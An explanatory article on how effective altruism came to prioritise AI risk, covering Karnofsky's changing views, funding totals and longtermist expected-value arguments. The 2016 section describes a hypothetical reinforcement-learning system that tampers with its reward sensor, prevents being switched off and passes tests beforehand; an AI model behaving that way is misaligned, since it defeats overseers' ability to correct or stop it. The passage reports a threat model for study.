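# Effective altruism's priority on AI alignment, and the criticisms of how it reasons

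## What effective altruism is and how it chooses causes

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and to act on them. People in the movement typically give part of their income to charities that they think do unusually large amounts of good per dollar, or choose a career by the same standard. It developed in the late 2000s and early 2010s, mainly around Oxford and the San Francisco Bay Area. Richard Chappell, a philosopher and EA proponent, listed the movement's three big causes for an AFP explainer that The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, published in October 2026: global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk, which he called the most controversial. Catastrophic risk includes the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, and the movement now devotes much of its money and talent to those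 dangers.

### From giving to giving well

The argument behind the movement is decades older than its name. By November 1971, poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people in East Bengal into destitute refugees. Donors had given about £65 million of the estimated £464 million needed to keep them alive for a year. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, the Australian philosopher Peter Singer (1972) argued that people in rich countries could not justify this response. His principle was that if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, we ought to do it. For example, someone who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, because muddy clothes are insignificant compared with the child's death.

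Most people accept this about the pond. Singer argued that this commits them to much more, because the principle makes no allowance for distance or for the number of other people who could help. A refugee ten thousand miles away has the same claim as a neighbour's child, provided that aid can reach both, and Singer thought that relief workers on the spot had made that nearly true. He also rejected the argument that nobody owes more than £5 if £5 from everyone would be enough, because it holds only if everyone else does give £5, and they do not. He concluded that giving to famine relief is a duty, and that spending the money on clothes one does not need is wrong. He knew that readers would find this too drastic, but he answered that ordinary moral habits are no evidence against the conclusion unless somebody can show a fault in the principle or the reasoning.

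Singer's essay is mainly about whether to give, and effective altruists added the question of where. If distance doesn't matter morally, donors can consider anyone their money could help, and the same sum may do far more for some people than for others. Toby Ord, then a young philosopher at Oxford, calculated that one charity could cure a person of blindness for around £24. According to the EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*, he could pay for about 42,000 cures over his life by earning an academic's salary and keeping a student's standard of living. If each cure had cost ten times as much, the same money would have paid for 4,200.

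Some programmes do more harm than good. The movement often cites Scared Straight, an American scheme that showed young offenders life in prison to frighten them off crime. *How to make a difference*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, the movement's main career-advice organisation, cites an official Washington State estimate that each dollar spent on the scheme caused more than $200 of social harm through extra crime. The guide also cites a study of scope neglect, the tendency to ignore the size of a problem, in which people offered about as much to save 2,000 birds from oil spills as to save 200,000. Because of findings like these, the movement prefers rough numbers to strong feelings.

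### The founding organisations

GiveWell came first, and grew out of the efforts of eight friends in finance who were trying in their spare time to decide where to donate. They found that charities rarely published useful information about whether their work succeeded, and that private foundations refused to share what they knew. In 2007 two of the friends, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, left their jobs to evaluate charities full time, with $300,000 from former colleagues, according to GiveWell's *Our Story*.

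Ord, his fellow philosopher William MacAskill and Bernadette Young launched Giving What We Can in November 2009. Its members pledge a share of their income, usually at least 10 per cent, which is far less than Singer's principle would demand. In February 2011 MacAskill and Benjamin Todd started 80,000 Hours, named after the approximate length of a working life. The two Oxford projects needed a parent legal entity to employ staff, and in December 2011 seventeen people involved voted to call it the Centre for Effective Altruism. They had not meant the name for the public, but "effective altruism" became the name of the movement.

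The largest funder linked to EA grew out of GiveWell. In 2011 GiveWell began a partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The partnership was named Open Philanthropy in 2014, became independent in June 2017 and has been called Coefficient Giving since November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) says it has helped the couple give over $4 billion. The organisations remain close, with Tuna on GiveWell's board and Hassenfeld on Coefficient Giving's (GiveWell, 2017, page since updated).

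Nobody, including these bodies, speaks officially for effective altruism. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs conferences and the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, but it cannot require anyone to hold a particular view. Membership is self-declared. In a 2014 survey, 813 respondents considered themselves members, and a 2019 estimate put the community at between 4,700 and 10,000 people. The movement's definition is also a proposal, which MacAskill made in *The Definition of Effective Altruism*. He wanted a definition that would fit what people in the movement actually do and that people with many different moral views could endorse.

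"EA thinks" is therefore an imprecise phrase. It may refer to a majority in a survey, the advice of 80,000 Hours, the grants of one very large foundation or the books of a few Oxford philosophers, and these can differ. It is also not always clear who belongs to the movement. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, says he is not part of it, though Karnofsky is his brother-in-law and former roommate.

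### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

A charity evaluator can compare two ways of preventing malaria. Whether to work on malaria at all, or on farmed animals or AI, is a question of cause prioritisation, the ranking of broad problems ("cause areas") to which people can give money or careers. The usual tool has three factors. The EA Forum's *ITN framework* credits Karnofsky with the first version, around 2013, and Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford, with the quantitative one that 80,000 Hours adopted:

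- Importance (or scale) is the good done for each per cent of the problem solved.
- Tractability (or solvability) is the percentage of the problem solved for each per cent by which resources increase.
- Neglectedness is the percentage by which one extra dollar, or one extra person, increases the resources.

Multiply the three, and the intermediate units cancel:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % solved) × (% solved ÷ % more resources) × (% more resources ÷ extra dollar)

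Lead poisoning shows how this works. According to Coefficient Giving, it causes around a million deaths a year, about as many as tuberculosis or malaria. Before the funder and its partners set up a dedicated fund in 2024, philanthropists spent $10–15 million a year on lead, less than 1 per cent of what went to either disease. An extra million dollars would have raised the resources for lead by 7 to 10 per cent, and those for malaria by less than 0.1 per cent. If a given percentage increase solved the same share of both problems, the million would have done about a hundred times as much good against lead. The tractability term measures that share, and the evidence for it is thinner. Coefficient Giving points to Bangladesh, where blood lead levels fell by roughly 30 per cent after the authorities acted on contaminated turmeric. This is encouraging, but one success cannot establish how tractable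 lead poisoning is as a whole.

Neglectedness matters because people tend to take the best opportunities first, so returns diminish as a field grows. Suppose progress grows with the logarithm of resources, so P = k ln R, where R is the resources already in the field and k is a constant. An extra dollar then yields k/R. Here k represents tractability and 1/R represents neglectedness, so an equally tractable field with ten times the money offers a tenth of the progress per extra dollar. 80,000 Hours considers the logarithmic curve the most plausible, but allows that returns may increase in fields with fewer than a hundred people. Where returns are constant or increasing, crowding is no longer a disadvantage. For this reason, MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder have proposed replacing neglectedness with "leverage", a measure of how existing work changes the value of more work. A field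 may also be empty because the problem is very hard, as many scientists believe of ageing.

Nobody can put precise values on the terms. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* scores each one on a logarithmic scale, where two points represent a factor of ten, and adds the scores. Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* records that in 2016 this method placed AI risk more than a thousand times above health in developing countries. 80,000 Hours doubts that such gaps are real and warns that different assumptions can greatly alter the result. The way an analyst draws a problem's boundaries can also alter it greatly. For example, "combating malaria" will look more pressing than "global health" because malaria is an especially promising part of global health.

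Importance is the factor that depends most on values. To compare different kinds of problems, 80,000 Hours uses a common scale, on which cutting the risk of human extinction by one percentage point counts as much as saving a billion years of healthy life every year. The organisation describes this as its considered judgement, but says the trade-offs are extremely uncertain and invites readers with other values to use a different scale. The choice of scale has large consequences because importance tends to determine which broad cause effective altruists choose. A writer in the movement makes this observation in *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)*, and adds that within a cause they argue over tractability.

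### Probabilities, the far future and AI

Much of what the movement now works on may never happen, so its members reason with probabilities. A credence is a degree of belief stated as a probability. Someone who gives a 10 per cent credence to an unprecedented disaster is stating how confident they are, since there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency. Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. By this measure, a 10 per cent chance of solving a whole problem is worth as much as the certainty of solving a tenth of it. 80,000 Hours scores projects this way, but grants that someone who dislikes risk might not value the two equally.

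An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Longtermism is the view that benefiting people in the far future is a key moral priority of our time. It extends Singer's impartiality about where people live to when they live. Longtermists give existential risks great weight because the future could hold vastly more people than are alive now. People who aren't longtermists can also worry about extinction, since it would kill everyone alive today.

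Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. AI safety is the wider field of preventing serious harm from AI, and it includes alignment, security and governance. The worry about existential risk is that people might be unable to stop a system that is far more capable than they are and pursues something nobody intended.

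### The rationalist community

That worry reached effective altruism largely from the rationalist community, which formed in the 2000s around the blog Overcoming Bias and then the forum LessWrong, which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Its members study cognitive bias and probabilistic reasoning, and Yudkowsky has warned since the 2000s that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. Rationalism is mainly about how to think, while effective altruism is about how to use money and time. The two movements share many members, but some rationalists reject the EA label and some effective altruists have little to do with LessWrong.

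Effective altruists took much of their concern with AI from the rationalists, along with a preference for stating beliefs as probabilities. Since 2018 the EA Forum has also run on code written for LessWrong, the rationalists' forum. The rationalists gained donors and a wider audience already used to comparing causes. In the 2014 survey of effective altruists, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's research organisation for AI risk, was the fourth-largest recipient of donations, behind three charities that GiveWell recommended.

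### Three questions about AI

Sociologists of science use the term "epistemic culture" for the habits, institutions and standards by which a group produces knowledge and decides what to believe. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina popularised the term by comparing particle physicists with molecular biologists, who handle evidence and organise their work differently. Effective altruism's epistemic culture includes its long forum posts, its habit of attaching numbers to beliefs, whose opinions newcomers trust, and its reliance on a few funders to pay for much of the research.

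Arguments about EA and AI often treat three separate questions as one: whether AI poses a risk of catastrophe, whether that risk should come first among the world's problems, and whether this community reasons well about it. Whether the risk is real depends on how AI systems behave and how fast they improve, not on who first raised the alarm. Someone can believe the risk is real and still put malaria first because they see no tractable way to reduce it, think the field already has enough money, or give less weight to people not yet born. A community can also reach a true conclusion through bad reasoning, for instance if most of its members believe it because people they admire do, and careful reasoners can be wrong when the evidence is poor.

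Claims about effective altruism and claims about AI need different evidence. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur and prominent donor to the movement, was sentenced in 2024 to 25 years in prison for fraud. His case is evidence of how well effective altruists judged a man whom many of them trusted, but it has no bearing on whether AI systems are dangerous. AFP reports that many members of the Trump administration accuse EA of feeding exaggerated fears about AI. That accusation concerns both the movement and the technology, and each part needs its own support.

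## How AI moved to the centre of the movement

Holden Karnofsky, the GiveWell co-founder, did more than anyone else to direct effective altruism's money towards AI. In 2012 he published a long argument against funding the main organisation working on AI risk. Four years later he made that risk a priority at Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving. He explained himself at length both times, so readers can see which of his reasons changed.

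### The Singularity Institute

The Singularity Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In Karnofsky's 2012 summary of its argument, someone might within 20 to 100 years build a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. The computer would probably have a utility function, which scores possible outcomes, and nobody could stop it from reshaping the world to make that score as high as possible. Human values are a tiny part of what such a machine could pursue, so unless its designers took great care, it would be "Unfriendly" and would in effect wipe out humanity. The institute wanted to work out how to specify a "Friendly" goal before anyone built the machine.

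Karnofsky first heard this in 2007, when GiveWell was just starting. According to his *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), he accepted from the start that very powerful AI was possible and that nothing guaranteed its goals would match human ones. But hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed the institute, and he assumed the experts had strong counterarguments that they weren't bothering to make. The staff's belief that they might build artificial general intelligence well ahead of everyone else also put him off. GiveWell (2010) published his view that AI carried enormous risks and upsides that deserved serious discussion, but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors.

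Meanwhile, the rationalists and the charity evaluators were drawing closer. In 2010 LessWrong published an article on giving generously and effectively, then held a contest for the best article on efficient charity, a subject rarely discussed there before. Karnofsky began to get more questions about donating to the institute. He had been able to say that it fell outside GiveWell's scope until 2011, when GiveWell announced GiveWell Labs, a project that was open to any kind of giving opportunity and later became Open Philanthropy.

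### The 2012 critique

Karnofsky answered on LessWrong, where the institute's supporters would read it. He argued that even a "Friendly" AI would be extraordinarily dangerous. He imagined that the institute had what it believed was an airtight safety argument for its design, checked by a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people. He still put the chance that switching the machine on would lead to catastrophe above 90 per cent. Cryptographers have decades of practice at proving systems secure, and they still find that a proof was wrong or had defined security wrongly. The institute would have to get everything right without experiments, and by its own account one small error could be fatal.

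Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI. Google Maps scores routes and shows the best one to the driver, who can take it or ignore it. He called software like this a tool. An agent makes the same calculation but carries out the best option itself. He argued that a highly intelligent tool would have no aims of its own and so no reason to trick anyone, and that people could use it to learn how to build an agent safely. Almost all existing software could run as a tool, so he expected the same of AGI, and he found no public argument from the institute that it couldn't.

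His remaining objection was that the theory would probably never matter. Specialised AI might transform the world well before AGI arrived, making any theory worked out in 2012 useless. He had earlier compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. He thought there was an over 90 per cent chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant, unimportant or nonsensical.

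Much of the post is about the organisation. Its staff seemed to believe they were unusually rational, but Karnofsky could find no achievements that supported this. They published little and set few goals by which anyone could judge them. In 2009 the institute lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Karnofsky concluded that donors would probably help its mission more by withholding their money than by giving it.

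Supporters often told him that the stakes were so high that even a tiny chance of success made the institute a good investment. He rejected this as a form of "Pascal's Mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger extracts money by promising a reward so vast that even a minute chance of it seems worth paying for. He noted that Yudkowsky and other leading figures at the institute also rejected the argument. He still considered reducing existential risk a fairly promising area for philanthropy, and planned to investigate it.

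Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, replied that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not answered clearly in writing. The tool–agent distinction met more resistance in the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. One commenter pointed out that people might follow a tool's long and complicated plan without understanding it, and could cause a disaster. A systems administrator said that at work he wrote programs that answered questions, and once they answered reliably he let them act with as little human input as possible. A tool may be safer than an agent, but users often have a good reason to turn their tools into agents. Commercial AI has since moved the same way, and companies now sell agents that write and run code.

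### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

The most important change in Karnofsky's views between 2012 and 2015 was in how he explained the experts' silence. He had assumed that some community of qualified people has thought about any important topic, and that their silence on the institute's claims meant they had good objections. In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked in AI. He gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the risks or afraid of looking unserious, but did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the risks. Open Philanthropy began a brief investigation in January 2014. By June he guessed that researchers were not acting even though action might well help.

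Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* that year. Karnofsky skimmed the book before its release and thought it made much the same case as the institute, only more clearly and carefully. He would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it. Instead it attracted a lot of favourable attention. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley, agreed that there was a "value alignment problem". Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing, and he saw no AI researcher use his own argument about tools and agents. Friends in the field told him that many of Bostrom's points were new to their colleagues.

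A conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 settled the matter for Karnofsky. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, listed Russell on the scientific organising committee, along with Peter Norvig of Google and two founders of the AI company DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg. Karnofsky acknowledged that the open letter that followed was too broad to count as an endorsement of Bostrom, but he thought he would have heard of any decisive objections by then. Conn (2015), writing for the institute at the end of that year, recalled that few AI researchers had worried about safety when the year began and that this had changed quickly.

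Karnofsky concluded that nobody clearly qualified as an expert on these risks. The risks raised a mix of technical and social questions that no branch of computer science had a practical reason to study, and he knew of no one who had clearly thought about them more than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff. He therefore no longer gave much weight to the lack of endorsements.

In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* he gives several other reasons:

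- He learned more about deep learning and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. These methods made it look easier to build an agent than a tool, and very hard to see how a system reaches its answers.
- MIRI had improved its management.
- He had studied the history of philanthropy, including about a hundred claimed successes, and found more cases than he expected in which donors had achieved something large mainly by thinking ahead, without much trial and error.
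- He had grown to trust the effective altruism community. Open Philanthropy's own reviews had favoured several causes that the community was already excited about, including farm animal welfare and pandemic preparedness, and he was particularly impressed by the researcher Carl Shulman.

He acknowledged that his social circle had also played a part, though he called it a relatively minor one. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Bostrom's institute before joining Open Philanthropy.

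The reception of *Superintelligence* was a fair test of Karnofsky's old view, because he had made a definite prediction, at least in his own mind, and it failed. But it tested only his explanation of why experts were silent. If researchers have not thought about a danger, their silence is no evidence that it is real or unreal. The case that the danger was real still depended on Bostrom's arguments and on forecasts about AI. One reason Karnofsky gives for his growing trust in the community is that it had been right about AI, so his two changes of mind supported each other to some extent. He says as much in the shorter version, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, published in September 2016, and adds that he was not certain he had been right to change his mind.

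### The 2015 conference at Google

By then the wider movement was arguing about AI in public. Effective altruists held a conference, EA Global, at Google's offices in Mountain View, California, from 31 July to 2 August 2015, where Russell and Elon Musk were among the speakers. Dylan Matthews of Vox, who shared the movement's aims, wrote about it in *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity*. He came away worried that effective altruism, which he wrote had begun mostly as a fight against global poverty, was increasingly about funding computer science research to prevent an AI apocalypse.

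The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015) summarises his explanation. He thought that white men from the technology industry dominated the movement and that their ideas reflected their class and interests. In his view, computer scientists had persuaded one another that computer science was the best way to save the world.

The blog post *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (2021) reprints the answer Matthews commonly got when he pressed attendees on whether they could reduce the risk at all. They told him that even a very small chance of success was enough, because 10^52 people might live in the future. On that arithmetic, lowering the probability of extinction by one part in 10^40 is worth a trillion lives. Matthews objected that the same logic could defend just about anything.

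Michelle Hutchinson and a colleague at the Centre for Effective Altruism answered him in *Effective altruism is a big tent*. They wrote that people focused on AI were in the minority, and that GiveWell, Giving What We Can and other organisations still worked mainly on the developing world. Some attendees had apparently called global poverty a "rounding error" next to AI, and they called this dismissal indefensible. They accepted that the movement was sometimes self-congratulatory and not diverse enough, but defended its interest in AI on the principle that effective altruism meant looking for the ways to do the most good, wherever that search led.

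Matthews had found a bad argument that was common among people at the conference. Karnofsky had rejected the same argument in 2012 and still did, but he had changed his estimate of the probabilities. He had also come to believe that key staff at MIRI and at Bostrom's institute generally expected to argue for probabilities of at least 1 or 10 per cent. Matthews's point about who attended the conference is harder to dismiss, since it applies to anyone whose judgement depends on the people around them. Karnofsky listed it among his own worries the next year.

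### The case Open Philanthropy acted on

In May 2016 Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI would be a major priority, and assessed it by the foundation's three criteria of importance, neglectedness and tractability.

His case for importance rested on what he called transformative AI, meaning AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He put the chance of this happening within 20 years (by 2036) at 10 per cent or more. He was moderately confident in that figure and highly confident that the chance was at least 1 per cent. He expected the effects to be good on the whole, but thought that authoritarians or terrorists might misuse the technology and that there might be catastrophic accidents. One of his examples was a reinforcement learning system that gets its reward from a sensor. If it became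 capable enough, it could tamper with the sensor so that it always reported the maximum, and then prevent anyone from switching it off. Such a system might pass every test beforehand, because tampering becomes possible only once it knows a lot about the world. His rough impression was that a global catastrophe of this kind was not very likely, because people would take precautions, but that the stakes could make even a modest chance very important. He thought no other possible development was as likely to change the world so much in that time, with so wide a gap between the best and worst outcomes.

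Many people worked on AI, but only a few organisations worked mainly on its risks, and most of those had ties to effective altruism. Karnofsky had worried in 2015 that the area was no longer neglected, because *Superintelligence* had brought in new money, including a gift from Musk. After reviewing the field, he decided that far more work would still be useful.

Tractability had long been his biggest reservation. He used to think that AI would change so much before it became dangerous that early technical work would be irrelevant. That objection was much weaker if there was a real chance of transformative AI within 20 years. Researchers had also shown him problems they could already work on, such as how a system might learn what people value from their behaviour, or recognise that its circumstances had changed. He thought that even if none of this work proved useful, it would train people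 who could help later.

Karnofsky acknowledged that the foundation's views might come from an "echo chamber" of close advisers and effective altruists. It had commissioned its survey of the field from Daniel Dewey, who had worked at Bostrom's institute and the Future of Life Institute and had been a research associate at MIRI. To hear from outsiders, Karnofsky and his colleagues asked to speak with 35 AI researchers, seeking out sceptics in particular, and 25 agreed. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected, and most of those they spoke to seemed broadly supportive. But most had not spent much time on the question, and a few prominent researchers who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk. The interviews are therefore weak evidence of what the field thought, although they fit his belief that it had not thought much about the risks.

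At first Open Philanthropy mainly committed senior staff time. By the autumn, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), it had given about $7.5 million in total to work on AI risk, including $5.5 million to launch a centre at Berkeley under Russell. In 2017 it gave $30 million to OpenAI.

### FTX, ChatGPT and a new name

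In 2022 AI safety briefly gained a second very large funder. Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, launched the Future Fund that February to support work on the long-term future. Beckstead ran the fund, and AI was one of its high priorities. By September it had committed about $160 million across its causes. In November FTX went bankrupt, and the fund's staff resigned, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. Some grantees lost money they had been counting on, and others had to consider whether the bankruptcy estate would reclaim what they had already received.

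AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) recounts that the movement grew steadily until the collapse of FTX damaged it badly. Open Philanthropy did not increase its giving to replace the lost money. Lucas Moore of Giving What We Can, who tracks effective-giving organisations' totals each year, puts Open Philanthropy's giving across all causes at roughly $650 million a year from 2022 until it rose in 2025 (*Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, 2026). During those years AI safety again depended heavily on the fortune of one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

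OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy. The rapid progress that followed gradually reduced doubts at Open Philanthropy. Alexander Berger, now its chief executive, had spent most of his time there on global health and wellbeing. He writes in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that he was initially sceptical that AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. In each of the last few years he half expected progress to slow, but it didn't. He has come to see continued fast progress as the default, although he notes that extrapolating this way can also drive bubbles.

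Better AI systems also let researchers run experiments on capable machines by early 2025, whereas in 2016 they mostly had to reason about machines that did not exist. Berger's staff concluded that the field was short of money and talent rather than useful lines of research. Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. That year 80,000 Hours made AGI the focus of its work, and in November Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving. The new name reflected the foundation's wish to advise many donors and had little to do with AI. In 2025 the foundation directed more than $200 million from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna, more than twice as much as in 2024.

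In March 2026 Berger warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, but within months it had. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and $352 million in August 2026 alone. Coefficient Giving expects the total for 2026 to exceed $1 billion. The head of this grantmaking says it is expanding mainly because transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and because new donors made rich by AI may soon bring more money than existing organisations could spend well, so those organisations need to grow now.

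The foundation now makes decisions much faster. One of Karnofsky's principles in 2016 was to seek a lot of input and reflect a good deal before making major grants. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator, and the foundation approved $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety 12 days after the first conversation. This speed makes sense if transformative AI is close, but if it is decades away, the foundation has given up some of its caution for little benefit.

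Several people from the earlier disputes now work elsewhere. Muehlhauser, who responded on behalf of the Singularity Institute in 2012, now makes AI grants at Coefficient Giving. Matthews joined its Abundance and Growth Fund in 2025. Karnofsky works at Anthropic.

### How much of the money goes to AI

In November 2026, Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* reported that nearly $490 million of Coefficient Giving's roughly $840 million in 2025 grants went to "long-term and existential risk", and only about $150 million to global health and development. These figures seemed to contradict Zachary Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, who had told AFP two weeks earlier that global health had received much more money than AI for many years.

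Jacobin counted one foundation, while Robinson was talking about the whole movement, which also includes GiveWell, a funder that gives only to global health. Moore's estimates for 2025 cover both the foundation and GiveWell, and he confirms that GiveWell's total excludes the money it received from Coefficient Giving. The dollar amounts for individual causes in his rows of the table are calculated from his percentages.

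| Source | Whose giving in 2025 | Total | Catastrophic or long-term risk | Global health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobin | Coefficient Giving | $840 million | $490 million | $150 million |
| Moore | Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | $500 million (50%) | $350 million (35%) |
| Moore | GiveWell | $490 million | none | $490 million (100%) |
| Moore | All effective giving | $2 billion | $600 million (30%) | $1 billion (50%) |

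Both claims are right. Coefficient Giving spends more on catastrophic risk than on global health, but the movement as a whole spent more on global health. The same was true in 2024, when catastrophic risk received about $240 million, a fifth of the $1.2 billion total. Funders other than Coefficient Giving gave more than that to global health, about $330 million.

Jacobin and Moore disagree about how much Coefficient Giving spent on global health. Jacobin used a public database of grants, and such databases miss unpublished grants. The two may also define global health differently. Their figures for long-term risk are almost the same, so the disagreement has little effect on the comparison with AI.

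Catastrophic risk also includes more than AI. Coefficient Giving spent about $500 million on such risks in 2025, of which $351 million, or about 70 per cent, went to technical AI safety, security and field-building, and $65 million went to biosecurity. Some of the rest probably paid for work on AI policy, which the $351 million does not appear to include.

Moore's figures also show that the shift towards AI comes largely from one funder, Coefficient Giving, which accounted for nearly all the growth in the movement's spending on catastrophic risks. Among the other funders, the share going to these risks fell from about 20 per cent in 2024 to about 10 per cent in 2025. Their total giving grew a lot, mostly because GiveWell's more than doubled, so the amount they spent on these risks stayed at around $100 million a year. The 86,000 or so people who gave through effective-giving organisations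 in 2025 therefore contributed little to the growth.

AI's share of the movement's money also differs from its share of attention. In 2015 staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism described the people focused on AI as a minority. In 2026 Robinson, who now runs the centre, told AFP that AI safety gets the most emphasis of any cause, though he thought it would be false to say effective altruism *is* AI safety.

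His statement about money may not hold for 2026, when Coefficient Giving expects to commit $1 billion or more to AI, about as much as the entire movement gave to global health in 2025. But global health giving is also growing, at both Coefficient Giving and GiveWell, and some of the AI money will be spent over several years. The 2026 total includes more than $70 million for Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, to spend over two years, and $68 million for the research organisation Epoch AI to spend over three.

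## The argument for putting AI first, and the philosophers' objections

Coefficient Giving expects to commit $1 billion or more to AI in 2026, money that could instead buy many mosquito nets and vitamin supplements. Effective altruists who favour spending it on AI usually agree that those programmes save lives cheaply, but they think work on AI does more good in expectation. They argue for this in two ways, either by counting everyone who might ever live or by counting only people alive now.

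### Counting future generations

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity with one that kills everyone. He thought the second would be many times worse, because it would also prevent all the lives that could have followed. David Thorstad, a Vanderbilt University philosopher and critic of the argument, writes in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that some of Parfit's followers concluded from this that reducing existential risk is astronomically more valuable than reducing poverty or disease. Thorstad cites Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord as the main sources of this view.

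The claim depends on how large humanity's future could be. The philosopher Christian Tarsney notes in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that humanity could survive for about 500 million years without leaving Earth. Bostrom estimates that there could be 10^52 future people if humanity masters interstellar travel and uploads minds to computers, a figure Amia Srinivasan cites in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse* (2015). Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue that effects on the far future mainly determine what we ought to do, at least in our most important choices.

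The argument also depends on the danger being real. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. People who share his view think most of this risk comes from new technology, above all AI and engineered pathogens, and little from asteroids and supervolcanoes. 80,000 Hours adds that the problem is neglected and tractable. In 2017 its co-founder Benjamin Todd guessed that spending $100 billion could lower the total risk of extinction by one percentage point.

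### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that spending $1 billion on AI safety lowers the chance of human extinction by 1 in 100,000. About eight billion people are alive, so the spending saves 80,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each.

Peter Singer gives figures for the alternative in an October 2026 column, *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*. Donors have given over $2.6 billion to the charities GiveWell recommends, and GiveWell estimates that this will save more than 340,000 lives, or one life for about $7,600. GiveWell's charities therefore win, but only while the guess about AI stays where it is:

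| Cut in extinction risk per $1 billion | Living people saved, in expectation | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | $1,250 |
| 1 in 61,000 | 131,000 | $7,600 (level with GiveWell) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | $12,500 |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | $125,000 |

If the money is ten times as effective as the example assumes, AI safety costs about a sixth as much per life saved as GiveWell's charities. If it is ten times less effective, AI safety costs about sixteen times as much. Serious guesses differ by much more than that. Todd's guess corresponds to the top row, if every billion dollars achieves as much as the last. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated in 2017 that $250 billion spent on biosecurity could remove at least 1% of the extinction risk from misused biotechnology. Depending on which of their figures for that risk one uses, this works out to a reduction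 in extinction risk of between 1 in 16 billion and 1 in 1.25 million per $1 billion.

Counting future people makes the choice of guess much less important. Suppose the population stays at eight billion, people live to eighty on average, and humanity lasts another million years if it avoids extinction now. Then 100 trillion people have yet to be born. Cutting the risk by 1 in 100,000 would save a billion of those lives in expectation, at $1 each. If the guess were a thousand times too optimistic, each life would cost $1,000, and AI would still be a much better use of the money. With Bostrom's 10^52 people, AI would be the better use under almost any guess above zero.

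This second calculation treats a life that never begins as a loss comparable to a death. Many people reject that premise, so they have no reason to follow the argument beyond the table. Thorstad's and Tarsney's objections are more surprising because both accept the premise for the sake of argument and still doubt that the future adds as much as the calculation suggests.

### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

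After the 2015 conference at Google, Dylan Matthews objected that such reasoning could defend just about anything. *A response to Matthews on AI risk*, a reply on the EA Forum, lists this with two other charges he made, that work on AI risk was self-serving and that it was self-defeating. The blogger Scott Alexander quotes the numerical part of the objection in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015). If 10^52 lives are at stake, a donation that cuts the risk by 10^-17 saves 10^35 lives in expectation, while one that cuts it by 10^-65 saves a ten-trillionth of a life. Matthews doubted that anyone understands AI well enough to tell these two cases apart, as the argument requires.

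Assigning a probability of 10^-65 also needs a justification, because it means being almost certain that the donation will achieve nothing. Similarly, an anonymous reviewer suggested to Tarsney that some of his more ambitious scenarios for space settlement might have a probability as low as 10^-1000. Tarsney thought this was overconfident but conceded that the evidence couldn't settle the question.

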